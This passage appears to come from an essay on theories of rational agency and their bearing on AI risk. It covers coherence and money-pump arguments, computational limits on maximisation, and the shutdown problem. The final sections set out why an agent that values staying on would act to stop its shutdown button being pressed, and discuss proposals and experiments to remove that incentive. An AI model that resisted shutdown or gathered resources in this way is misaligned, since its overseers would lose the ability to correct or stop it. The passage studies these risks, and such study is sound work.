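Programs can also cooperate without being copies if they can read each other's code. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. FairBot's design ensures that the system can prove this conditional for the statement "both FairBots cooperate", so it can also prove that they cooperate. FairBot never cooperates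 with a program that defects against it, as long as the system proves only true facts about what the programs do.

### Whether rationality has a simple core

All this work assumes that a simple mathematical theory of rational agency exists and would help us understand real agents. Some AI safety researchers doubt this, and one of them named the assumption "realism about rationality". The sceptics suggest that intelligence may be more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Momentum has an exact equation that works for billiard balls and planets. Fitness is also a useful concept, but nobody can write a short equation for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body and surroundings. If intelligence is similar, a perfectly rational agent may be as poorly defined as a perfectly fit animal, and studying one may reveal little about the untidy workings of a brain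 or a neural network.

Defenders reply that biology would be much poorer without the theory of evolution, even though fitness is hard to calculate. They also see the ideal agent as a starting point that later work can bring closer to real machines. The move from AIXI to limit-computable reflective agents is a modest example.

The sceptics can accept that a rough theory is useful and still doubt that engineers could build much on it. Programmers can build a search engine without thinking about the logic gates underneath, because the gates behave almost exactly as theory predicts. Researchers could use a theory of rationality that was right only in outline to decide what to look for in an AI system, but they would need a more precise theory to argue that the system is safe.

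Ebtekar and colleagues currently defend the idea of a simple core. They regard Solomonoff induction as the best possible learning with unlimited computation, and cite preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. The results on AIXI suggest that this defence is stronger for prediction than for action, because a bad prior causes a predictor to make only a limited number of errors but can determine an agent's behaviour indefinitely. Levine, who considers unlimited computation a serious drawback of the utility-maximising picture, wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure in AI systems, which would give both sides something to test. The sceptic who coined the term "realism about rationality" has since come to endorse a view close to it.

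Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something counts as an agent, and what its goal is, depends on choices the observer makes. An observer could treat a stick as part of the person holding it or as part of the environment. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could count as having that as its goal. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so the observer needs a further principle to pick out a meaningful goal.

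Agency's dependence on a frame of reference need not rule out an exact theory of it, because momentum depends on a frame too. A seated train passenger has no momentum relative to the train but a great deal relative to the track. Physics has exact rules for converting measurements between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues leave even a mathematical definition of a frame for agency to future work.

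## What limited computation does to the ideal

No computer can run AIXI exactly, even in principle. An agent choosing from a finite list of options with known probabilities can in principle compute the best one, but doing so may take more steps than any machine could carry out. Heylighen argues that every agent with a realistic utility function faces this obstacle, and that scenarios in which such an agent destroys humanity are therefore "astronomically implausible".

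### The frame problem

In the 1960s, AI researchers describing the world to machines in formal logic found that they had to spell out everything an action leaves unchanged, such as a block's position when it is painted. They called this the frame problem. Heylighen uses the term more broadly, to mean that it is impossible to examine every sequence of events that might matter to a decision.

The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game has about 60 turns, so there are about 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, lines of play, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer using a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10,000^500 = 10^2000 forms. Outside games and texts, nobody can even list what might happen next. Heylighen calls a realistic utility function "physically uncomputable" because a computer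 made of every particle in the universe could not search all these possibilities.

Heylighen applies this to a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have to list everything that could get in its way, including hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds, then work out how to deal with each one and how the remedies interact. Replacing wood with metal, for example, prevents termite damage but introduces the risk of rust. Animals and language models cope with the same world because their many evolved or learned values direct them to a few relevant options. Heylighen argues that a machine which ignored all such values in favour of one utility function would be overwhelmed.

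### Finding the best route without listing them all

Heylighen is right that no machine could list these sequences, but an agent can often find the best of many options without listing them. Suppose a driver wants to cross a 20-by-20 grid of city blocks from one corner to the opposite one. There are 137,846,528,820 shortest routes, and traffic makes some blocks slower than others. A computer that timed a million routes a second would need 38 hours to find the quickest.

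Dynamic programming finds the quickest route almost instantly by working backwards from the destination. At each junction, the computer records the quickest remaining time and which way to go. Suppose the block to the east takes 3 minutes and leads to a junction 10 minutes from the end, while the block to the north takes 5 minutes and leads to one 7 minutes from the end. The computer records 12 minutes and "go north". The grid has 441 junctions and 840 blocks, so the calculation takes 840 additions, one for each block.

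This works because the remaining time from a junction does not depend on how the driver got there. The same method could find the best of the 10^2000 answers if an answer's quality were the sum of a score for each pair of neighbouring words. It would take about 50 billion additions, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Real answers are harder to score because of long-range connections, such as the last paragraph having to fit the first, and the number 10^2000 does not measure this difficulty.

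In chess, different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so a program can merge many lines of play. But the computer scientist John Tromp estimates that chess has about 5 × 10^44 legal positions, which is still far too many to work through.

### Problems without a shortcut

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) attributes the difficulty to choice spaces that are both very large and unstructured. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) gives the usual definition of a tractable problem as one that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. With 100 items, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30. Many choice problems are NP-hard, meaning that they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.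 Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

*Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) gives an example of such a problem, in which a hiker wants to pack the most valuable set of items with a total weight of at most 265.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
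|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

A "greedy" hiker takes the items with the most value per unit of weight, which are items 1 to 5, worth 322 in total. These items leave 42 units of weight unused, and the lightest remaining item weighs 43. The best pack is items 2, 5 and 8, which weigh exactly the limit of 265 and are worth 375. There are 1,024 possible packs, and each extra item doubles the number.

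People find such problems hard for the same reasons computers do. In an experiment that Bossaerts and colleagues describe, participants had five minutes to fill each pack from a set of 10 to 12 items. About 77% found the best pack when the greedy rule was enough, but only about 7% did when a solver would have had to fix four items by trial before the greedy rule could complete the pack. Participants did worse on the harder packs despite putting more effort into them.

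Bossaerts and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility is intractable in most situations, for machines as well as people. They also reject the defence that people merely act as if they maximised it, because anyone whose choices always maximised expected utility would have solved the same intractable problem, whatever their mental process.

These results concern the worst case, and the hiker's problem is usually easier. If the weights are whole numbers, dynamic programming can solve it by filling in a table with a row for each item and a column for each unit of weight. With 100 items and a limit of 2,650, the table has about 265,000 entries, compared with 10^30 possible packs. The method is impractical only when the weights are very large or very precise. Standard algorithms can also get within 1% of the best value in polynomial time. Some other problems are intractable even to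 approximate, but Bossaerts and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how hard everyday decisions are.

A more general result comes from the economist Camara, in *Tractable Choice* (2023). It concerns agents that make many decisions at once, such as investors choosing among thousands of shares. If the agent treats income from every share alike and P ≠ NP, exact maximisation of expected utility is tractable only when the utility function has the form

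*u*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₁) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ),

where *x*ᵢ is the income from share *i*. An agent with this function can consider each share separately. An investor who cares about the square root of total income cannot, because the value of one share's income depends on how the others do. For that investor, exact maximisation is NP-hard, although a diminishing value of money is one of the oldest ideas in decision theory.

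Camara also shows that trying to satisfy the axioms can make a limited agent worse off. For many objectives, some tractable methods guarantee at least half of the best achievable payoff. But assuming a slightly stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, no tractable method that exactly maximises the expected value of some utility function can guarantee any fixed fraction of that payoff.

One could object that nobody needs a method that works in every case. Camara imagines a program that solves 99% of problems in a minute and takes a year on the rest. Stopping it after a minute and guessing is sensible, but the resulting choices are not always optimal, so they do not meet the standard definition of rationality. Camara takes this as a reason to relax the definition.

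Limited computation can also favour expected utility over some rival rules. An expected utility maximiser that faces a tree of choices and chance events can work backwards from the ends, as the driver did, because the expected utility of a branch depends only on what lies ahead. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012) contrasts rules that allow this with Choquet integrals, for which finding the best strategy is NP-hard in general. Buchak's risk-weighted utility belongs to that family. Even for expected utility, though, the tree may be too big to write down.

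### Good choices from a small search

Chess programs make strong moves without examining the whole game. With about 30 legal moves per position, looking two moves ahead for each player leads to about 30^4 = 810,000 positions. A program can skip most of these without changing its choice. If one reply to a move would capture its queen, and it has already found a safer move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies to the first move. If the program examines moves in the best possible order, this technique, called alpha–beta pruning, reduces the 810,000 positions to about 1,800.

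The program then needs a way to evaluate the positions where it stops looking. A simple heuristic, or rule of thumb, is to count pieces, with a queen worth nine pawns. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, instead learned its evaluations by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and which side is likely to win. The program then explores the promising moves and revises these estimates based on the positions it reaches.

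In a 1,000-game chess match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It evaluated positions well enough to more than make up for examining a thousandth as many, although learning to do so had taken a great deal of computation.

AlphaZero is a counterexample to Heylighen's claim that a single overriding goal brings the frame problem back. Heylighen accepts that an agent can avoid the explosion of possibilities by "hill-climbing", which means taking whichever next step looks best on some local measure of progress. AlphaZero's training rewarded only the result of the game, yet it produced such a measure without a broad set of human values.

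Heylighen's better reply is that more computation greatly improves performance at chess, coding and proving theorems, but helps less with societies, markets and the weather, because they are uncertain and no amount of reasoning can supply missing information. AlphaZero had exact rules, a clear result and unlimited practice games, while a machine trying to take over an economy would have none of these. This is a good reason to expect worse approximations to the ideal in the open world, and perhaps slower progress, but it does not make approximation impossible there.

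AI agents already act in open settings to some extent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes agents that receive a goal in ordinary language and plan as they go, even though their designers have not listed the possible behaviours or supplied a complete model of the task. It also reports recurring failures, including runaway use of resources and hostile content that redirects an agent's behaviour.

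### Satisficing and the cost of thinking

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, thought theories of choice should start from the limits on real decision-makers. He proposed that people satisfice, which means they take the first option they find that meets a preset standard, called an aspiration level.

Suppose someone is looking for a flat. Flats are equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, and the effort of each viewing subtracts 2 points from the final result. With an aspiration level of 80, the person takes the first flat that scores at least 80. One flat in five does, so the search takes five viewings on average and subtracts 10 points. The accepted flat scores 90 on average, for a net result of 80. An aspiration level of 60 or 90 would give a net result of 75.

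Choosing the best aspiration level turns satisficing back into maximisation that accounts for the time and effort of searching. The statistician I. J. Good defended a similar standard in 1971, under which a rational agent maximises expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of deliberation. But working out how long to deliberate also takes time, and it can be harder than the original decision. A flat-hunter, for example, would have to know how flats vary before seeing any, and then calculate the best aspiration level from that.

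### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by evaluating whole programs instead of single decisions. They distinguish between computable behaviour, which some program eventually produces, and feasible behaviour, which a program on a particular machine produces in time. A program that searches chess to the end computes the best move, but it would run out of time in any tournament.

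Their standard is bounded optimality. A bounded-optimal program for a machine *M* is

*l*ₒₚₜ = arg max V(*l*, *M*, **E**),

where *l* ranges over the programs that *M* can run, and V is the expected utility of running *l* on *M* in the set of environments **E**. A machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be best. The utility function belongs to the designer's problem, and the best program need not contain any representation of it.

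Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters. In one example, the machine can run three procedures, and its time runs out at a random moment between 0 and 10 seconds. A procedure's value is its accuracy multiplied by the chance that it finishes in time.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Time | Value | Time at double speed | Value at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
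| Quick | 0.2 | 2 s | 0.16 | 1 s | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 s | 0.25 | 2.5 s | 0.375 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 s | 0.21 | 3.5 s | 0.455 |

The most accurate procedure becomes the best choice on a machine twice as fast as the original. So the best program depends on the hardware, even though the task and the utility function stay the same.

The machine can also run several procedures in turn and act on the best result it has when time runs out. Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm and prove that it finds the best sequence. In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7%, without extra hardware, when letters arrived at around six a minute.

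They also construct a program that works without being given the deadline in advance. It runs the best program for a 1-second limit, then the best for 2 seconds, and keeps doubling the limit. Suppose a program designed for the actual deadline would answer after 5 seconds. The general program has an answer at least as good once it finishes the 8-second stage, which takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. The same fourfold speedup is enough to make up for not knowing the deadline, whatever the deadline is.

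The mail sorter is a very simple agent, and Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a larger range of programs. They therefore also define a weaker standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would match any rival running on the original machine.

### Resource rationality

Cognitive scientists apply a similar idea to people in resource-rational analysis, which explains apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time, attention and memory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work that explains habits as a way to avoid effortful planning, and excessive attention to extreme events as a result of sampling possibilities efficiently. They recommend using this approach to infer what people want. An AI system that allowed for people's limited planning could recognise a failed plan as an attempt at a goal, instead of concluding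 that the person wanted to fail.

Something still has to find the efficient methods, and some defenders of resource rationality say that evolution has already done most of the searching. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) prove that this search is itself NP-hard, even if the methods only have to be good enough on average. They show that a known NP-hard problem can be translated into this search problem, so a fast general solution to the search would also solve the known problem quickly. An exhaustive maximiser is easier to design, because a short program can list every option and choose the best, but that program would take far too long to run.

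Training an AI system is also a search for a good program, so there is no general guarantee that training will find the best one the system's hardware could run. But this is again a worst-case result, and Rich and colleagues suspect that the real world is "friendly" and tends to present problems that minds can solve. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* adds that good shortcuts can exist without being easy to discover. If famous competitors usually win, guessing that the more famous one will win works well, but the rule's success does not explain how anyone would come to use it.

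### AI risk without exact maximisation

Heylighen's conclusion does not follow once we allow for approximation. A paperclip-making machine could deal with the likely obstacles and respond to others as they arose, as companies do, without having to remove every possible one. To defeat people, it would only have to plan better than they do, and people cannot search every sequence of events either.

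The basic case for instrumental convergence also holds for agents with limited computation. A chess player who cannot see how a game will end still has good reason to keep the queen, because it is useful in most of the positions that might arise. Money and computing power are similarly useful to an agent that cannot plan far ahead. Limited foresight may even give an agent more reason to acquire such flexible resources, although this does not show that a real AI system will want them.

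Detailed predictions from a utility function are less secure. The mail sorter's best program changes with its speed, so predicting what a system will do requires knowing its hardware, its training and the shortcuts it uses, as well as its goal. A good goal does not guarantee safety either, because a system that pursues it by approximation can still make serious mistakes, as the greedy hiker does by leaving out the most valuable item.

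Approximation also weakens the claim that more capable systems must obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Developers mostly select systems for their results. If Camara's trade-off applies to a task, a system that breaks the axioms can guarantee a better result than any tractable system that satisfies them, so pressure to perform well could favour incoherent choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that advanced AI might have enough computing power to solve every problem that matters in practice, which would remove the trade-off. But if the computation needed doubles with each added item, a machine a million times faster could handle only about 20 more items in the same time.

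## The argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility

Representation theorems apply to agents that already obey the axioms, so the prediction that advanced AI will maximise expected utility needs a separate reason to think that it will obey them. Coherence arguments are meant to provide that reason by showing that an agent that breaks an axiom can lose something it values and gain nothing in return.

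### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

Omohundro first made the argument in 2007. In a talk on the website Self-Aware Systems (2007), he asked why the economist's rational agent should be the right model for machines as different as neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem provers. He answered that self-improvement removes irrationalities and vulnerabilities from any starting design, so all such systems converge on the same kind of agent. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) traced that kind of agent to von Neumann's work in economics. In a talk the next year, Omohundro explained why a machine would need a utility function. If it plays both chess and checkers, it needs some way to weigh one against the other when it must choose between them.

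Eliezer Yudkowsky developed a version of the argument that does not depend on machines rewriting themselves. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, argues that an AI system will probably look to humans as if it has a consistent utility function and consistent probabilities if the process that made it powerful has removed all the self-defeating behaviour that humans can see. Yudkowsky also put more weight on the mathematics. He described the relevant theorems as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", and thought that no rival to expected utility had comparable support.

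### A money pump with prices

Arbital's example of a money pump is an agent that prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose it has a slice of pineapple pizza and a dollar, and will pay a cent to swap its slice for one it prefers.

| Trade | Slice afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Pineapple | $1.00 |
| Pineapple for onion | Onion | $0.99 |
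| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | $0.98 |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | $0.97 |

After 33 rounds the agent has the same slice and one cent. Its strategy was dominated, meaning that an available alternative was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Here that alternative was to refuse every trade. An agent can lose money this way even without a swindler. In Omohundro's version, someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis.

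This simple pump fails against an agent that knows all three offers in advance. The agent can predict that it would pay to swap mushroom for pineapple, so trading onion for mushroom would leave it with pineapple, which it likes less than onion. It therefore makes only the first trade, paying one cent for a slice it prefers.

Other pumps work even against agents that plan ahead, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson relies on pumps of this kind in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose the agent starts with the onion slice and knows that it will face these choices in order:

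1. Pay one cent to keep the onion slice and stop trading, or continue.
2. Swap the onion slice for pineapple and stop trading, or continue.
3. Swap the onion slice for mushroom, or keep it.

If the agent reached the last choice, it would take the mushroom slice. At choice 2, continuing would lead to mushroom, so the agent would take pineapple instead. At choice 1, continuing would lead to pineapple, so the agent pays the cent to keep its onion slice. It could have kept the slice for free by continuing twice and then refusing the mushroom.

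The money pump shows that an agent that acts on circular preferences at every choice will follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation, but not that this situation will ever arise. The agent could avoid the dominated strategy by resolving at the start to keep the onion slice, but it would then have to act against its preference for mushroom at the last choice.

Avoiding circular preferences is also a much weaker condition than obeying all four axioms. Suppose an agent prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, but is indifferent between onion and mushroom. Its preferences aren't circular, but they violate transitivity. A different money pump works against this agent. Starting with mushroom, it pays a dollar for pineapple and another for onion, then accepts a dollar to go back to mushroom, losing one dollar overall. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between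 onion and mushroom, an extra dollar may not persuade it to make the last trade, so the pump can fail.

### What the cited theorems say

Writers on AI risk have often appealed to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that cannot be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT) checked the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves this. Representation theorems do not involve losses, and Dutch book arguments do not constrain preferences. Cox's theorem, which they also often cite, shows that degrees of belief that meet certain conditions can be converted into probabilities, and it does not involve preferences either.

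The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved, comes closest. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment without knowing which of two diseases a patient has. The utilities are:

| Treatment | First disease | Second disease |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Tossing a coin between A and B has an expected utility of 5 whichever disease the patient has, so C is dominated. C is also never the best treatment, because at least one of A and B has an expected utility of 5 or more, however likely each disease is. The theorem generalises this connection. Roughly, a strategy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible circumstances.

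However, the doctor's table already contains utilities. Arbital's summary of the theorem likewise starts from "a quantitative utility function on outcomes". Thornley points out that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, which is a large part of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish. He finds a similar gap in Omohundro's original derivation, which leaves out completeness and continuity and treats a lack of circular preferences as transitivity.

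Some readers objected that Thornley was only disputing a name, since the theorems clearly relate to coherence. He replied that people can use the name however they like, but the premise about dominated strategies is still unproven. Gustafsson's money pumps do not prove it, because they rest on assumptions about how agents make a series of choices. His pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so much of the argument depends on whether an agent with preferential gaps can avoid losses.

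### An agent that cannot rank two options

The owner of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album has such a gap. Let A be the egg with an extra dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The owner prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between A and B or between A-minus and B.

Suppose the owner has A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A-minus. Neither trade goes against the owner's preferences, so the owner might make both and end up a dollar poorer. Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997. But the owner's preferences don't require either trade, unlike the pizza eater's, which required every step.

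Thornley proposes that an agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the owner who has given up A for the album will refuse A-minus and keep the album. This is consistent with the owner's preferences, which never ranked A-minus above the album. The pizza eater, by contrast, could avoid its loss only by refusing a slice it preferred.

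Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. It would not have turned down X if both Y and Z were worse than X. The policy could require it to act against its preferences only by ruling out Y, as worse than X, and leaving Z, which is worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X by transitivity, so the agent would not have turned down X.

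The policy has to take the past into account. A simpler rule, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth suggested, is to trade only for something strictly better. That rule also prevents the loss but can miss gains. An owner who starts with A-minus would refuse to swap it for the album, even if the next offer were to swap the album for A.

Thornley's policy needed one correction. Suppose an agent turns down $50 for a gamble with a 90% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $10, and wins only $10. If someone then offers $45 for the $10, the original policy forbids the agent to accept, because $45 is worse than the $50 it turned down. Thornley therefore limited the policy to cases where the agent has not learned how any gamble turned out since turning down the earlier option.

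Sami Petersen later gave a formal choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences. Roughly, the agent compares whole plans, adopts one that is not worse than any other available plan, and keeps to it. The owner has three plans, which end with A, A-minus and B, and never follows the one that ends with A-minus because it is worse than the one that ends with A. The rule also excludes taking the gamble without the final trade, because "take the gamble, and accept $45 if it pays $10" is a better plan.

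Gustafsson has a stronger money pump for completeness, in which an agent's preferences are supposed to compel every step. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it has already passed up. Under this principle, someone who holds B may rationally take A-minus, even after turning down A. But going from A to B to A-minus is irrational as a whole, so Gustafsson concludes that the first step must be the mistake. A rational agent would therefore have to choose A over a later choice between A-minus and B, and he uses this requirement to construct the pump.

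Even if the principle is true of rational agents, a prediction about AI also requires that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have passed up. A system that follows Thornley's policy does not ignore them. Bales still suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to predict behaviour, but he does not argue for this in detail. Thornley's position is more convincing, because a capable system could easily remember the options it has passed up, and doing so would protect it from loss.

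Thornley's assumption that the agent knows what trades are coming is less secure, and he has since become less convinced that it is reasonable for predicting what advanced AI will do. An agent that cannot foresee its trades is easier to exploit, which may give it a reason to have transitive preferences. But complete preferences would not fully protect it. It might still turn down a good option because it mistakenly expects a better one, and no change to its preferences would prevent that.

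### The price of full protection

Bales accepts for the sake of argument that money pumps exist for completeness, transitivity and independence, but still finds the argument for expected utility maximisation unsound. One problem is that violating continuity need not expose a system to a guaranteed loss. Suppose an AI system gives infinite negative value to an outcome in which infinitely many people suffer. It would pay a penny to remove a risk of that outcome, whether the risk was 10%, 1% or one in a billion. This looks strange, but the system gets a real reduction in risk for its penny.

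It might also be hard to exploit such a system. A swindler could offer infinite value in return for £100, but the system would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether it could do more with the money elsewhere. Bales suggests that we could either drop continuity and use a more general model or keep it as a simplifying assumption. The more general model allows more kinds of behaviour, so it may predict less.

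Bales's other objection is that a system may do better by remaining exploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote, although this can produce circular preferences. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose a board's three directors, Alice, Bob and Carol, vote on options X, Y and Z. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's ranking is consistent, but the board's majority preferences form a cycle. In principle, a consultant could charge the board for switching from Y to X, from X to Z, and from Z back to Y.

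Companies face fierce competition, so we might expect them to have abandoned majority voting if this weakness cost them much. Bales infers that either such exploitation is rare or the benefits of voting outweigh it. The example is only suggestive, because directors would presumably notice and stop if they were paying to return to a plan they had just abandoned. Even so, a successful organisation does not need a decision procedure that is safe against every possible series of offers.

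To money-pump an AI system, someone would have to know its preferences, want to exploit them, and control the things it wants. A swindler who could do all this might find it easier to lie to the system, since satisfying every axiom would not protect it from false information. An investor with consistent preferences can still lose money to one who knows more about the stock market.

Protection also takes effort that developers could spend on making a system better at detecting fraud or understanding markets, and checking a large set of preferences for consistency takes computation. An AI system designing its successor might even want to leave circular preferences in place. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the only way to make the successor consistent is to have it prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to replace C with A, which the original system would regard as paying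 to make things worse.

Greater intelligence may not make an agent more likely to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying them. One explanation is that a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

Bales concludes that advanced AI will probably not be fully protected from exploitation. He still expects some pressure towards behaving approximately like an expected utility maximiser, especially in common situations where exploitation is a serious risk. He also notes that the claim that AI will maximise expected utility predicts nothing without some limit on what the utility function can be, because we could otherwise describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function.

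### How defenders reply

Some defenders say the argument never needed perfect consistency. One commenter on Thornley's post argued that an extremely powerful AI system could break the axioms over one tiny matter that never comes up, without weakening the case for AI risk. Arbital's version already allows for this, since it concerns only failures that humans can see. This is a good reply to Bales, whose weaker conclusion is much the same. It does not answer Thornley, because an agent with many preferential gaps can follow his policy and avoid dominated strategies in every situation, including those that matter in practice.

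Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that he would swap unranked goods in whichever direction completed a money pump, since an agent with no preference between them would not object. Thornley's policy is designed for this case, and an agent following it would object to the swap that completed the pump. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that was neither an expected utility maximiser nor dominated. He added that an agent is also dominated if it passes up free money, even if nobody takes money from it.

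Gaps in an agent's preferences can lead to losses of this kind. Suppose we represent an agent's incomplete preferences with two utility functions, and the agent accepts a trade only if it lowers utility on neither function. The agent will be offered one of two trades, with equal probability.

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Trade 1 | +3 | −1 |
| Trade 2 | −1 | +3 |
| Expected result of refusing both | 0 | 0 |
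| Expected result of accepting either | +1 | +1 |

If the agent decides case by case, it refuses whichever trade arises. It would do better on both functions by committing in advance to accept either one. Wentworth, who had defended agents with incomplete preferences, later argued along these lines that such agents have a reason to remove the gaps in their preferences. An agent that added the two functions together would accept both trades without needing a commitment.

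But the agent needs only a good plan for these trades, not a complete ranking of everything. If it compares whole plans, it will reject refusing both trades. It could still accept only trade 1, for an expected result of +1.5 on the first function and −0.5 on the second, because neither this plan nor accepting both trades is better than the other on both functions. The agent can therefore keep the gap in its preferences. In this decision it would behave like a maximiser with some particular weighting of the two functions, but it could use a different weighting in the next decision.

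Thornley's policy may also make an agent's preferences look more complete over time. Once the owner has turned down the album for the egg, the policy rules out choosing any worse version of the album, as if the owner preferred the egg to it. Thornley accepts that after enough varied decisions the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but adds that this might take a very long time or never happen. The agent must also store its past choices, though this seems easy for a capable machine.

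Other defenders expect training to remove the gaps. One argued that an advanced system would work out whether the egg or the album was more valuable. This seems plausible when the system lacks information, but less so when it knows everything about both objects and still cares about them in different ways. Reinforcement learning might also push a system to rank everything, because it scores all results on a single numerical scale. But a system that learned its values from people might learn their gaps too.

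Thornley agrees that developers who tried to build the most powerful agent they could, without a good understanding of it, might well end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. He mainly disputes the claim that a powerful agent that doesn't start out as a maximiser will later be driven to become one.

### Which versions survive

No theorem forces every capable agent to maximise expected utility. An agent with preferential gaps can also keep them without suffering avoidable losses.

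The argument against circular preferences is much stronger. If a system regularly wastes resources by cycling through the same options, both the system and its developers have a reason to fix this. Arbital's claim about visible failures holds in this limited form, although a system with no visible cycles could still have many gaps in its preferences.

A conditional version of the argument also survives. If a system already has complete and transitive preferences over outcomes, the complete class theorem gives it a reason to choose as if it had consistent probabilities. Anyone who uses this version has to explain why training would produce such preferences. Bales's claim about approximate maximisation survives too, but it concerns only the direction of the pressure, and the size of the effect is an empirical question.

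All this leaves room for developers to build a capable system that breaks an axiom on purpose.

### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

The main proposal of this kind comes from Thornley's work on the shutdown problem, the problem of designing an agent that pursues goals competently, shuts down when someone presses a button, and does not try to control whether anyone presses it.

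An agent that cares how things turn out usually has a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4. Suppose also that the probability that someone presses the button is 50% if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent the press, and 90% if the agent tries to cause it.

| Action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
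| Prevent pressing | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4 |
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 |
| Cause pressing | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 |

An agent that values staying on more than shutting down will try to prevent shutdown. If it values shutting down more, it will try to cause shutdown. Thornley proved a general version of this result without assuming the full expected utility axioms. Making the agent exactly indifferent would remove both motives, but any small change in the value of either outcome would bring one of them back.

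A preferential gap does not have this weakness. Thornley proposes that an agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length. It would prefer three coins to two if both histories ended with a shutdown at noon, or if both ended with one at midnight. It would have no preference between two coins before a noon shutdown and three before a midnight shutdown, and adding a coin to either history would not create a preference.

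Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues to train such agents. Their agents move around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. The training method reduces the reward for histories of the same length, so that an agent does not favour one length. The researchers then measure two things:

- **Neutrality** is −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*), where P(*l*) is the probability that the agent's history has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that splits 90–10 scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0.
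- **Usefulness** is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its history, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

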